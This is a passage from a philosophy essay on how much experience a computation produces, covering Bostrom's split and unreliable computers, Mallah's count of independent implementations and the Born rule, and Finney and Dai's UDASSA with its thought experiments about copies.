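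We could also question whether there was only one computer at the start. The top halves of the wires and gates already carried all the right signals, and might have kept working if the bottom halves had vanished. If we count the top half as a computer before step 3, the sheet creates nothing new, and a thicker computer may contain more experience. This idea comes up again with Hal Finney and Wei Dai. Almond, who joined two computers wire by wire, also wanted the redundancy in the joined machine to count, whereas Bostrom thinks joining them completely turns two experiences into one.

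### Duplicating circuits piece by piece

Step 3 can happen gradually. In Bostrom's Case 1, the engineer fully separates one component at a time. She might begin by giving every logic gate a twin and merging the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. This creates thousands of tiny parallel paths but no second experience, because a single gate is too simple to have one.

She then lengthens the parallel stretches, so that signals pass through two gates before they merge, and eventually through a large part of the computer. Bostrom's rule is that a separate stretch adds whatever experience it would have produced on its own. Suppose the engineer builds a second set of the circuits that let the simulated person hear a tune, runs both sets for a minute, then removes the new one. If those circuits alone could produce the experience of hearing the tune, it occurred twice during that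 minute, while the rest of the person's experience occurred once.

Here, more or less of the experience can be duplicated. Each duplicated fragment exists exactly twice, so we can still count in whole numbers.

### Leaky insulation and unreliable gates

In Case 2, the engineer inserts a sheet through the whole computer at once. The sheet is thin enough at first for current to pass through, and she thickens it until none can. Bostrom models an imperfect sheet as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal through with probability P. At P = 1 the sheet has no effect, and at P = 0 the two halves are separate.

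If each device makes its random choice only once, before the program starts (Case 2a), some components end up separate and others connected. We can then apply the rule from Case 1. We can also apply it to a run with only a few random choices.

Case 2b is harder. Each device now repeatedly either blocks signals or lets them through, with a high probability P of letting them through. Normally this would make the halves act as one computer, but every device might happen to block the way every time. If P is 0.9 and the devices make only a hundred choices in total, the chance of this is 10^−100. In such a run the halves are in fact separate, but not reliably so. Bostrom suggests that a system may need a certain amount of reliability to implement a computation at all. Since reliability comes in degrees, the second experience might too, and he wonders whether there could be 1.78 identical experiences.

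Rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid the problem, because it also arises for a single computer with bad parts. Bostrom's example is an AND gate, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The gate follows this rule with a probability of 95% and otherwise chooses its output at random. A computer made of such gates would nearly always go wrong, but once in a while it would get through the whole program correctly. He distinguishes three ways this could happen:

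| Case | How the run comes out right | Does the computer implement the program? |
|---|---|---|
| 2b(i) | Every gate has a reliable core that chance can disable, and chance disables none of them | Yes |
| 2b(ii) | Chance disables some cores, but their random outputs happen to be correct | No, it only mimics the program |
| 2b(iii) | The gates have no reliable core, only a certain probability of responding correctly, and all of them happen to do so | To some degree |

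The first two verdicts follow Klein. In 2b(i), the gates have the right dispositions and use them. In 2b(ii), chance has switched some of these dispositions off. If the random outputs are fair coin tosses, almost all lucky runs are like 2b(ii). Over a thousand operations, the 95% gates have about one chance in 100 billion of producing only correct outputs. Only about five in a trillion of those runs involve no malfunction.

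Fractional experiences come from 2b(iii). Bostrom imagines gates that respond correctly 99% of the time simply because that is how they are. He considers a series of computers that all complete the program correctly, beginning with perfectly reliable gates and ending with gates whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. The first computer implements the program and the last doesn't. For the computers in between, we can't say that some parts of the experience exist and others don't, because all the gates in each computer are equally unreliable. A sharp cut-off would mean that a tiny loss of reliability removed a whole rich experience. So Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly from one mind to none, and that a computer partway along the series might have 0.85 of a mind.

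The same reasoning gives numbers between one and two for the leaky sheet, if each pair of half-separated components is disposed to act sometimes separately and sometimes together.

Bostrom gives no formula for the 0.85, and the result depends heavily on which one we choose. We could score gates on a linear scale from 0 for random output to 1 for perfect reliability, so a gate that is right 99% of the time scores 0.98. If we average the scores of a computer built from such gates, it has 0.98 of a mind. If we multiply the scores over a thousand operations, it has about two billionths of a mind, and that fraction keeps shrinking as the program runs. Because neurons are noisy, multiplying might also imply that humans have almost no experience.

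The verdicts also depend on details that no test of the gates would reveal. A gate with a core that fails 2% of the time, and that outputs the result of a coin toss when the core fails, is correct 99% of the time, just like Bostrom's probabilistic gate. But at each step of a lucky run, the first gate's core is either fully working or disabled, while Bostrom's gate has only a probability of working correctly. If there is always some hidden fact about whether a component worked, 2b(iii) never arises.

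### Less pain that hurts just as much

Bostrom considers calling the new quantity "intensity" but warns that this is misleading, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one. A pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 units in his sense feels exactly the same. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has it instead of two. Fractional minds are therefore unlike drowsy people, infants or simple animals, whose experiences may be less clear or less detailed. Those cases might also involve a change in quantity, but the change in quality makes it hard to tell.

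The distinction matters for anyone who adds up suffering. Suppose a severe pain has a value of −100 and a moderate one −30. On Bostrom's account, 0.3 units of the severe pain and one unit of the moderate pain might contribute equally to a total, even though they would feel different. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are.

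Bostrom also allows us to describe it as indeterminate whether the unreliable computer implements the program. Fractions would then replace our ordinary concept of a mind with a more precise one. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) distinguish a system that contains exactly 0.3589 of a conscious subject from one where there is no fact about whether it contains one subject or none. They defend only the claim that at least one of these is possible, because on most scientific theories the processes behind consciousness have no sharp boundaries. They admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system amount to 0.8 of a subject instead of some other fraction.

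Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider the objection that nobody can imagine being a fraction of a subject. They answer that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because it asks for the one definite way things feel to something that has no fully conscious, definite experience. Bostrom can't simply use this answer, because his 0.3 units of pain feel entirely definite. His difficulty is explaining what the other 0.7 would add. His comparison with two people works well for whole numbers, but it assumes that we can extend the count to fractions, which is what the objector finds hard to understand.

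### What fading qualia can no longer show

Chalmers's argument from replacing neurons one at a time is called the fading-qualia argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) presents it using Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game, and Robot, who has the same functional organisation but is made of silicon chips. We suppose for the sake of argument that Robot is unconscious. Between them is a long series of people, each with one more neuron than the last replaced by a chip that does the same job.

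Chalmers rejects the idea that consciousness disappears suddenly somewhere in the series, because replacing a single neuron would then have to switch off a rich experience, and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for that to happen. So if Robot is not conscious, consciousness must fade along the way. Joe, who is halfway along, might then see tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. But Joe's brain works just as Dave's does, so he says, and apparently believes, that he sees bright red. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person with nothing wrong with him could be so mistaken about his own experience, and he concludes that Robot is conscious. Searle imagined a more dramatic case, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object.

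Bostrom points out that Joe's experience could fade in quantity while its quality stays the same. Joe would see bright red, as he says, and wouldn't be overlooking anything, but there would be less of that experience than in Dave. Bostrom claims only that Chalmers's argument can't rule out that Robot is unconscious. Bostrom's own examples give no reason to expect fading here, since the chips work as reliably as the neurons did. A critic of Chalmers would need a separate reason to think that silicon reduces the quantity of experience.

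Mogensen objects that Bostrom has to say what happens at the end of the series. If the quality stays the same until the quantity reaches exactly zero, a rich experience does suddenly disappear, but the last step removes very little quantity. If about 10^11 neurons contribute equally, losing the last one removes a hundred-billionth of the original quantity. Mogensen describes somebody writing "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again in fainter pencil. The sentence still describes bright socks until there is no sentence left to read. Mogensen uses this example to make sudden disappearance seem less absurd, and Bostrom can use it the same way.

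Mogensen's own reply to Chalmers relies on vagueness. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, and it is vague how many neurons we can replace before something is no longer a brain. Then there may be no fact about whether Joe has Dave's experience, though he definitely has no other experience. This vagueness differs from having less of an experience, because "somebody is in pain" doesn't become more true when a second person is in pain.

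The order in which neurons are replaced is a problem for both Bostrom and Mogensen. If surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision, Joe might lose his sight completely but keep his hearing, and be unable to notice. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. He considers this the weakest point of his reply. Bostrom seems to need a similar assumption, or else the quantity of Joe's visual experience could fall to zero while the quantity of his other experiences stayed at one. Yet in Case 1, Bostrom assumed that a duplicated part of a computer could produce a fragment of experience by itself. To keep both assumptions, he would have to explain why the parts of an experience can double separately but not fade separately.

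### Many conversations on one machine

The copper computer has a counterpart in the data centres that run chatbots, where the same processors handle many conversations at once. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, supposes that the computation behind one chat would be conscious if run alone, and asks how many minds there are when a cluster of processors interweaves it with others. There might be many, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

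At step 3 of Bostrom's example, the two computers become independent in two ways. Each can then respond to a different input, and each can survive damage to the other. Interwoven chats are independent only in the first way. Changing one user's question need not affect another user's answer, but a broken processor could interrupt both chats. Bostrom's reasoning suggests many minds if separate responses to inputs are enough, and fewer if separate parts are also necessary.

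What we take a digital mind to be also matters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews several candidates that Chalmers has proposed for chatbots. One is the physical instance, a model running on particular hardware. Another is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever the hardware. Suppose a company runs the same conversation on two machines, exactly in sync, so one can take over if the other fails. There seems to be only one virtual instance, but if the machines are conscious, Duplication implies two experiences.

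Estimates of the future number of digital minds could differ for the same reason. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses one method that predicts how widely people will adopt such systems for various purposes and another that starts from the production and efficiency of AI chips. A backup machine that repeats every step of a conversation uses more chips but serves no one new, so only the second method has an obvious reason to count it.

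## Mallah's count of independent implementations

Bostrom counted experiences in whole numbers but moved to fractions when he considered unreliable gates. Jacques Mallah, a medical physicist, tries to keep to whole numbers. He uses a strict yes-or-no criterion to decide which interpretations are genuine implementations, then takes the measure of a mind to be the number of independent implementations of its computation. Two separate computers running the same simulated person give her twice the measure that one does, and a wall that fails the criterion gives her none.

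### Limits on what a physical state may reveal

Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (2014) starts from two criteria that he calls naïve. First, the mapping must take each physical state to at most one state of the computation. Second, if the system is in a mapped state, or were put in one, the next different computational state it reaches must be the one the rules require. A system made of a clock and a dial meets both criteria, so Mallah follows Chalmers in dividing the computation's state into parts called substates.

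Chalmers kept these parts separate by giving each its own region of space. Mallah uses a weighing scale to show that this isn't enough. Suppose eight weights of 1, 2, 4 grams and so on, up to 128, each have their own spot on the scale. Each weight stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. Every combination has a different total, so we can label each pointer position "prime" or "not prime". The scale then seems to test whether eight-digit binary numbers are prime, but we did the testing when we wrote the labels. If we reverse the code for the 16-gram and 1-gram weights, so that a missing weight stands for 1, an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

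Mallah's solution is to limit what a physical state can reveal, using two rules of "basic independence":

- The physical state behind a substate must not reveal the earlier substates that determined it, except as far as the substate's own value does.
- It must not reveal the other substates at the same moment.

The scale breaks the first rule because its pointer's position identifies a single number, while the answer "prime" leaves 54 possibilities. A dial with 256 positions breaks the second rule if we read its position as eight separate bits. The two rules exclude clocks, dials and Chalmers's exploding machine, whose strings record its entire history. They therefore provide the further condition that Chalmers was looking for, and they predate Anderson and Piccinini's condition about information by ten years.

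Mallah allows two exceptions. The first, which he calls inheritance, applies to cases like a grid of lamps with only one lit. The lit lamp's row and column numbers both depend on all the lamps, but shuffling the columns would not change the row, so the two numbers can count as separate substates. The second, transference, covers programs that use two numbers to choose which memory cell to update, as when drawing a picture on a screen. The memory can then count as a two-dimensional grid, even if its cells are in no particular arrangement.

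He also offers variants. One allows for the possibility that a real pointer might keep slight traces of its past, which would break the rules even if the mapping didn't use them. It groups neighbouring positions with the same label and considers only what the group reveals. The scale still fails under this variant, because its prime and non-prime positions alternate too often. Another variant allows only linear mappings of continuous quantities, so that pouring water from a cone into a cylinder can count as cubing a number but not as calculating some other function. A third restricts mappings so that a steadily advancing clock doesn't count as a one-bit oscillator, and a fourth replaces steps in time with logical implications, in case time isn't part of fundamental physics.

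Mallah compares these options to describing an object as round or as rubber, since both descriptions can be true regardless of who is looking. Having several options is fine for describing machines, but if two variants disagree about whether a machine has a mind, a computationalist has to choose between them. Mallah intends his main proposal for minds, though he thinks a detailed theory of the human brain might need a criterion better suited to analogue systems.

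Mallah keeps the requirement of counterfactual robustness. Maudlin had objected that idle machinery can't matter, and Mallah replies that idle parts still obey the laws of physics and so still have "if-then" properties. To answer Bishop, he imagines removing a brain's neurons one by one while somebody supplies the remaining neurons with the signals the missing ones would have sent. Eventually what remains of the brain is too simple for any thought, so the person's consciousness must have shrunk along the way, though she could never have noticed.

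The same could happen if the replacement parts only replay a recording, so Bishop's argument fails. It could also happen with silicon chips, and Mallah accepts that Chalmers's replacement argument fails too. His criteria ignore what a system is made of, but he can no longer use Chalmers's argument to defend them.

### The Problem of Size

Mallah's *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) explains why we can't simply count every valid mapping. Suppose each switch in a computer can take any whole-number value from −n to n, but every switch is currently at either +s or −s. The computer treats the sign as a bit. A mapping that recognises only certain magnitudes would still be valid if s were one of them. If n is 3 and s is 2, the mapping could recognise {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3}.

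In general there are 2^(n−1) such lists. A computer whose switches have 20 possible magnitudes would therefore run its program 1,024 times as often as one whose switches have 10. Mallah calls this the Problem of Size. He says that if the program were a person, a brain with large switches would be equivalent to a large population and could demand corresponding voting rights.

Mallah thinks these mappings describe a single implementation, because none of them could start in a different computational state from the others. He proposes counting only independent implementations, using the set of mappings that yields the most of them. Because the count is a maximum, it does not depend on an observer's preferences. For ordinary computers, the count is typically proportional to the number of machines running the program.

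Mallah considers three conditions for independence. Under a separate-variables rule, two implementations must satisfy the rules of basic independence, as if they were two substates of one large computation. A free-start rule requires only that we could, in principle, start each implementation in any state, whatever states the others are in. Under a shared-start rule, which is looser still, implementations can begin from the same state if they end in different ranges of physical values.

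He returned to the problem in a 2017 blog post, *Independence Criteria for Implementations*, which argues that measure shouldn't depend too strongly on a brain's size or flexibility. Suppose only one of a linear system's many channels is active. A mapping can add any selection of silent channels to the active one without changing the result. Many of these sums pass the separate-variables rule, so the count again grows exponentially with the number of channels, and Mallah concludes that the rule is unsuitable. The free-start rule doesn't solve the problem by itself either, so he adds a condition that a silent channel doesn't meet: if a mapping uses a region that other mappings don't share, differences in the substates it reads from there must require differences in that region.

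Repetition causes another difficulty. Under the free-start rule, a machine that goes from A to B, back to A and then to B again implements "A then B" only once, because we can't set the second A independently of the first. In the 2007 paper, Mallah leaves open whether unavoidable repetition should count, since a repeat computes nothing new. If repetition doesn't count, a machine that goes through the same painful cycle a thousand times might suffer no more in total than if it went through it once.

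### The Born rule as a test

Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome of a measurement a number called an amplitude. According to the Born rule, an outcome's probability is proportional to the square of the size of its amplitude.

In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs in some branch of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* explains that a world has one past but many futures. Mallah takes the probability of an outcome to be the share of observers' measure associated with it. Suppose a particle's spin can be up or down, and up has three times the amplitude. The Born rule assigns up a probability of 90%, but if each branch contains one observer, counting observers gives 50%. After a hundred such measurements, most branches would contain records of about 50 ups, whereas physicists find about 90.

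Counting branches also gives the wrong distribution of measure over time. If a person's measure doubled with each branching, nearly all of it would be in her last years. Mallah, writing in 2007, pointed out that he would have been extremely unlikely to find himself in that year if his measure in 2017 were so much greater.

The online essay *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* describes a related problem, in which a person arranges to be split into a trillion similar copies if she wins a lottery and merged again afterwards. If her chance of winning is one in 100 million, counting the copies gives winning about 10,000 times as much weight as losing when she wakes up. Mallah could reply that measure doesn't have to stay constant, so merging the copies removes the measure that splitting added. The lottery player would still have to accept that she should expect to wake up a winner.

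Mallah doesn't want to add the Born rule as an extra law. The rule concerns what conscious observers see, so he thinks such a law would probably amount to dualism, and the existing physics might already imply a different rule. He also rejects others' attempts to derive the Born rule. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), he criticises the derivation by David Deutsch and David Wallace, which relies on principles of rational choice, and recommends a computationalist approach instead.

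Mallah's own most direct proposal uses the free-start rule. A wavefunction contains the amplitudes of all the branches, and its independent implementations correspond to components at right angles to one another. A branch can have infinitely many such components, so we need a way to compare infinite counts. His Equal Norm Regularization Conjecture is that we should cut every branch into perpendicular pieces of the same length, ε, and then let ε shrink toward zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, k such pieces combine to a length of ε√k, so a branch of amplitude a contains a²/ε² pieces. With amplitudes of 3 and 1 and pieces of length 0.1, the spin-up branch has 900 pieces and the spin-down branch has 100, which agrees with the Born rule.

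This result depends on the pieces having equal lengths. If we instead cut each branch into the same number of pieces, the probability is 50% again. Mallah admits that a critic could say he chose equal lengths because they give the right answer. He claims only to have shown that counting *could* agree with the Born rule. The number of pieces may also be limited, since work on black holes suggests that a finite volume has only finitely many distinct states.

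Another proposal assumes that weak, random waves fill the space of possible physical configurations. To implement a computation despite this noise, a mapping has to combine signals from a large enough volume, V, of the space. The signal grows in proportion to the amplitude times V, but the noise grows only with √V. A branch with three times the amplitude therefore needs only a ninth of the volume, so it has room for nine times as many implementations.

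This works only if the noise is about equally strong in every branch. Mallah calls the difficulty the Rocket Problem. If a laboratory launches a rocket only when the spin is up, the spin-up branch moves into an unusual region with less noise and more implementations. Planning the launch would then make spin up more likely. He tentatively concludes that noise from other branches can't give the Born rule. Noise left over from the beginning of the universe might be uniform enough, but this relies on unknown physics. Brains might also form by chance in the noise and outnumber ordinary observers.

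Under the shared-start rule, a larger amplitude gives a computation more possible end states, and their number could grow with the amplitude squared. But copying an end state, or letting it last longer, might then increase the number of implementations. Mallah finds this strange and assumes for most of the 2007 paper that the rule is false. If none of his proposals works, he would consider changing the physics, for example by adding a continuous fluid of hidden particles guided by the wavefunction.

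In 2007 Mallah concluded that the Born rule could follow from computationalism under certain assumptions, but it wasn't clear that it must. By 2014 he called the assignment of probabilities an open question. He mentioned that physically larger parts of a system might have more measure, which would favour branches with larger amplitudes, but said that this assumes the quantity it should explain. His blog, *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics*, lists "Born Rule compatible?" among its topics, and he says there that he intends to write another paper on the quantum case.

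The test is also less strict than it sounds. Mallah can choose among several independence rules and several ways of handling infinite counts, though he warns that a computationalist can't treat every parameter as free. A failure also wouldn't necessarily count against his measure, because the many-worlds interpretation might be at fault instead.

### Counting and simplicity in a doubled computer

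Suppose an engineer gives every circuit in a computer a twin and joins each pair so that both circuits always hold the same value. Later she separates the twins to make two computers. We can compare Mallah's count, using the free-start rule, with the two weights based on Almond's finding algorithms, or finders. As before, we assume the shortest finder has 60 bits and the second set of circuits provides another of the same length.

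| | One set of circuits | Two joined sets | Two separate computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallah's count | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortest finder only | 2^−60 | 2^−60 | 2^−60 |
| Sum over finders | 2^−60 | 2^−59 | 2^−59 |

Only Mallah's count depends on whether the two sets are connected. This dependence seems right for the fully joined machine, which works like a single computer with thicker parts.

Partly joined machines are harder to count. If a wire forces one pair of switches to agree, the two computers can no longer start in every combination of states. Taken literally, the free-start rule would reduce the count from two to one because of this wire, even though everything else remained separate. This is the kind of sudden drop that Almond wanted to avoid. Mallah could relax the rule, but he would then have to say how much two implementations can share.

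The approaches also disagree about encryption. If a 128-bit key determines which memory cells have their 0s and 1s reversed, the mind still passes Mallah's criteria and counts as one, although its shortest finder might need 128 more bits. If later encryption mixed the cells so that the physical state behind one substate revealed others, the count would fall to zero. Mallah would therefore tell the person in Almond's example to expect the blue ball with 50% probability up to some step and 0% afterwards. Unlike the people Almond was criticising, he could explain what was special about that step.

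Simplicity doesn't automatically pass the quantum test either. Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, argues that counting observers conflicts with treating the wavefunction as real, and turns to data compression instead. In the spin example, a finder has to specify which branch to search. If this takes one bit for either branch, both get the same weight, which is the same wrong answer as counting branches. If it takes an average of 0.15 bits for up and 3.32 bits for down, the weights are nine to one, which is correct. But choosing those lengths requires already knowing that squared amplitudes matter.

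## Finney and Dai's universal distribution over experiences

UDASSA starts from the experience, whereas Mallah starts from a physical world and counts the implementations in it. UDASSA treats an observer-moment as a string of bits, such as a detailed brain scan in some standard format. The observer-moment's measure is the string's weight in the universal distribution (the "UD" in the name), which is the chance that a random program prints the string. "ASSA" stands for the absolute self-selection assumption, under which a person should regard her present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probability proportional to measure.

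The same weighting appeared earlier as a way to repair Almond's share of finding algorithms. Almond's algorithms receive a complete description of a physical system, but a UDASSA program gets no input and must also produce the system. With UDASSA, we therefore don't need to decide whether an encrypted mind's "system" is the computer or the whole room.

### The everything-list

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, started the mailing list where the view took shape. Dai's *ANNOUNCE* (1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and asked what probability a person should give to being in each one. A few months later, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai listed four ways to spread probability over observer-moments. Two start by weighting whole worlds. One of these gives each observer-moment the full weight of its world, and the other divides that weight equally among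 the world's observer-moments. Dai rejected the full-weight method at once, because simple worlds with very many observers would outweigh all others. Neither method works for a world with infinitely many observers. The remaining two apply the universal distribution directly to observer-moments, and Dai noted that they depend less on what counts as an observer.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, named the view. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) assumes that only information objects exist, including integers, universes, records of computations and observer-moments. The number 3 has a very short program and therefore a very high measure, so Finney admits in his *Summary of UDASSA* that his principle seems to suggest that you might be a table or the number 3. He answers that we should compare ourselves only with objects of similar nature and complexity. This is sensible, but someone still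 has to say which strings count as experiences.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have reached the same view independently. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (Christiano 2011) proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. The title refers to the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that every mathematical structure exists. Dai replied that Christiano's proposal had been his own main approach until he gave it up, and Christiano added a note crediting him. Like Almond, Christiano suspects that a mind's computation doesn't have to run on anything physical.

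### A universe and an address

Finney suspects that an experience can be produced by a two-part program far shorter than one that just lists the experience's bits. The first part runs a universe with simple laws and a simple initial state. The second part goes to a particular place and time in that universe, reads the activity there by some general rule, and prints the resulting pattern.

We can see how this works with small invented numbers. Suppose the universe takes 1,000 bits to specify and the rule for reading brains takes 500. The universe has 2^40 places where a brain might be, all equally easy to name, so picking one of them takes 40 bits. The whole program has 1,540 bits. A direct list of the experience, by contrast, takes 10,000 bits. Counting only these programs, we get:

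| Copies of the brain in the universe | Programs that print the experience | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 program of 1,540 bits | 2^−1540 |
| 2 | 2 programs of 1,540 bits | 2^−1539 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 programs of 1,540 bits | 2^−1530 |
| One in every place | 2^40 programs of 1,540 bits | 2^−1500 |
| None | 1 program of 10,000 bits | 2^−10,000 |

A second copy doubles the measure because it provides a second address that works. If every place holds a copy, every address works, so the address's 40 bits do not reduce the measure.

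In every row with copies, the measure is 2^−1500 multiplied by the fraction of places that contain a copy. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, credits Dai with a general version of this rule, in which a universe contributes its own measure multiplied by the fraction of its resources that go into the observer-moment. Finney drew several predictions from it, including that the universe should not be much bigger than it must be for people to exist. Another is that if engineers ever miniaturise minds, we should be surprised to be one of them unless there are enough of them to make up for their size.

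The observable universe's hundred billion or more galaxies don't necessarily rule out the first prediction, because doubling the number of places adds only one bit to an address. A universe a trillion times larger than necessary can still give an experience more weight than a compact one if its laws are 50 bits shorter. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second of its history so far takes only about 330 bits.

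The universal distribution works for infinite universes. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Dai (1999) told Bostrom that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite list. Weighting by program length automatically gives an uneven distribution. Suppose the places form an endless row, and a simple code uses 1 bit for the first place, 3 bits for each of the next two, 5 bits for each of the next four, and so on. These groups have total weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The total measure is therefore finite even if every place contains a copy of the same brain, but the first copy gets four times as much measure as the second.

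Finney was more worried about the many-worlds interpretation, where an address must also specify a branch. After 1,000 splits into two equal branches, the address needs another 1,000 bits, so each branch has almost no measure. He considered giving up many-worlds, but a universe with truly random events has the same problem, because its program would have to list their outcomes. He ended up suggesting that quantum events only look random and come from a short formula.

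That seems an overreaction. Splitting spreads the measure over more and more different experiences without reducing the total. A person in a universe that splits should therefore expect to see results that were individually improbable, as anyone who tosses a coin a thousand times does. Christiano later put the randomness into the reading rule, which uses random bits to pick a branch in proportion to its squared amplitude. In Mallah's example with amplitudes of 3 and 1, nine-tenths of the possible random bits then lead to spin up. As with Randall's data compression, the squares come from physicists' observations. But a program that used squares until today and another rule tomorrow would be longer, so UDASSA gives a reason to expect the Born rule to keep working.

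### Walls, damaged brains and recordings

In *Re: MGA 1*, Finney (2008) compares brains with rocks. He had once estimated that a two-part program for a human observer-moment needs only tens of thousands of bits, while the raw data of the neural activity runs to billions. As with Almond's finders, a program that starts from a rock or a wall must contain the whole pattern. It could instead ignore the wall and locate a brain, but then the pattern would come from the brain. If the brain's program has 30,000 bits and the rock's has a billion, the brain contributes 2 to the power of 999,970,000 times as much to the experience's measure. Finney says that in this sense we "really are" brains.

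He then considers Alice, whose neurons malfunction while cosmic rays happen to make them fire exactly as they should have. This resembles Bostrom's computer whose disabled gates happen to give the right outputs. Finney asks how much this episode contributes to the measure of her usual experience, rather than whether she is conscious or a zombie. If a single neuron fails, the reading rule can probably correct the error, and nothing changes. If thousands of neurons fire but their synapses release nothing, a rule that tracks synapses will print the wrong pattern. Fixing it might take hundreds of extra bits, which would reduce the contribution by a factor of at least 2^100, and Finney would then call Alice a zombie.

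That verdict depends on which rules are available. Suppose another rule ignores synapses, reads only the firing of neurons, and is 10 bits longer than the first. It would still print the right pattern for Alice, so her measure would fall by a factor of only about 1,000. Finney also notes that different ways of scanning a brain give different answers, and he regards the choice between them as an empirical matter for psychology and computer science. We could use those sciences to find out which rules are short, but only if we already know which pattern represents the experience.

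This account can give a recording of a brain state far more measure than the brain state itself. A brain state might last a tenth of a second, while a recording of it might last a century, about 30 billion times as long. The recording's address can therefore be about 35 bits less precise, and if the recording is as easy to read as the brain, it has about 30 billion times the measure. Almond's approach already had trouble with an idle disk that holds a log of a mind. Finney accepts the result for recordings and even suggests that we might be living in simulations that somebody has saved. I think the result counts heavily against the view, at least for anybody who thinks that having an experience requires something to happen.

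The program that picks out an encrypted simulation can also use information from anywhere in the universe. Issa Rice's *UDASSA*, a wiki page, considers a mind under homomorphic encryption whose key has been destroyed. The program can run the universe up to a time when the key existed, copy it, then continue to the encrypted computer. No such key ever existed for a wall. But the program has to locate the key as well as the computer, and if an address takes 330 bits, the program would be shorter with a 128-bit key written directly into it. Copying the key from the universe's history shortens the program only if the key is much longer or easy to find from the computer.

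### The computer two atoms thick

Christiano applied UDASSA to a version of Bostrom's divided computer in which a computer two atoms thick runs a simulated person. An engineer can split it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both run the same simulation. If the split changes how much experience there is, we again have to find the moment when the change happens. Christiano asks about layers that could already run independently while they touch, and about separate computers that regularly compare their states and destroy themselves if the states differ.

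He prefers to say that the thick computer counts double. If pointing to a thin computer takes a 40-bit address, the thick one has two such addresses, one for each layer. Together they contribute 2 × 2^−40, or 2^−39. After the split, there are still two 40-bit addresses, so the total stays the same and no moment during the split needs special treatment. He had concluded in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that simulations don't have substrate independence, and he welcomed this.

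Dai asked whether Christiano could accept the consequences. Suppose you live in a simulation on the thick computer, and its keeper lets you choose between moving to a computer one atom thick and a coin toss that shuts the simulation down if it lands tails. If your future on the thick computer has measure 2, moving reduces it to 1. The coin toss leaves it at 2 or 0 with equal weight, which also averages 1. If only total measure matters, you should be indifferent.

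Almost anyone would rather move, since running on a thinner computer would feel exactly the same. Christiano had already committed himself to something close to indifference, though, when he wrote in the discussion of his first post that two copies with a probability of one-half are no different from one copy for certain. A person who accepts this about whole copies has little reason to reject it for layers of atoms. But I suspect most people are more confident that thickness doesn't matter than they are in any theory of copies.

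The doubling also depends on how the program finds the computer. One commenter imagined the thick computer losing a layer if a coin lands heads. If the program locates minds by plain coordinates, heads would halve the number of addresses that work, and the simulated person should expect tails with odds of two to one. A program could instead locate the computer early on and then follow it through time. Losing a layer would hardly affect such a program, so the odds would stay about even. Splitting the computer would still divide the measure, because the program would need an extra bit to specify which half to follow.

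UDASSA gives each observer-moment a measure but has no rule for which later moment continues an earlier one. In Dai's example, a person is copied, and then the copy is copied. The three resulting people have about equal measure, which suggests a probability of one third of being the original. Calculating step by step gives one half, because the person has an even chance of being the original after the first copying, and the second copying doesn't involve the original. Dai thinks a strict believer in UDASSA would say that there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming your copy, only a distribution over moments.

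### Why Dai moved away from it

Dai came up with UDASSA and then moved away from it, as he says in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai (2007) gives one of his reasons in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will never let you out, but will support your family if you win a game. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, and you have to say whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they give the same answer.

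Across the ten equally likely results, there are 91 copies of you where the die shows 0 and nine where it shows something else. By the self-selection assumption, you should be 91% confident that it shows 0. But if you answer "no", your family gets the money in nine cases out of ten. Dai would answer "no". He concludes that we should think directly about the outcomes we care about and don't need the probability of being one copy or another.

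Finney replied that if the copies lived apart for a few days and became different people, the argument that you were probably in the larger group would be compelling, but you would still answer "no" for the sake of your family. He thought this showed a flaw in the example, since people would disregard the probability even when they were sure it was right. Dai took it as further support for his view.

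Finney seems right that the example doesn't refute the 91%. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, pointed out that the scientist copies you but not your family. If each copy instead won a private reward for its own correct answer, and you wanted as many copies as possible to win, you should say "yes". But Dai's narrower point still holds. Knowing how likely you are to be in each place doesn't by itself tell you what to do.

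Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objects that the universal distribution gives no weight to anything a computer couldn't produce, such as a device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. Dai feared that people would build UDASSA into an AI, which would then be unable to believe such a device existed, whatever evidence it saw. He still thought UDASSA could be a step toward a more general account of rationality.

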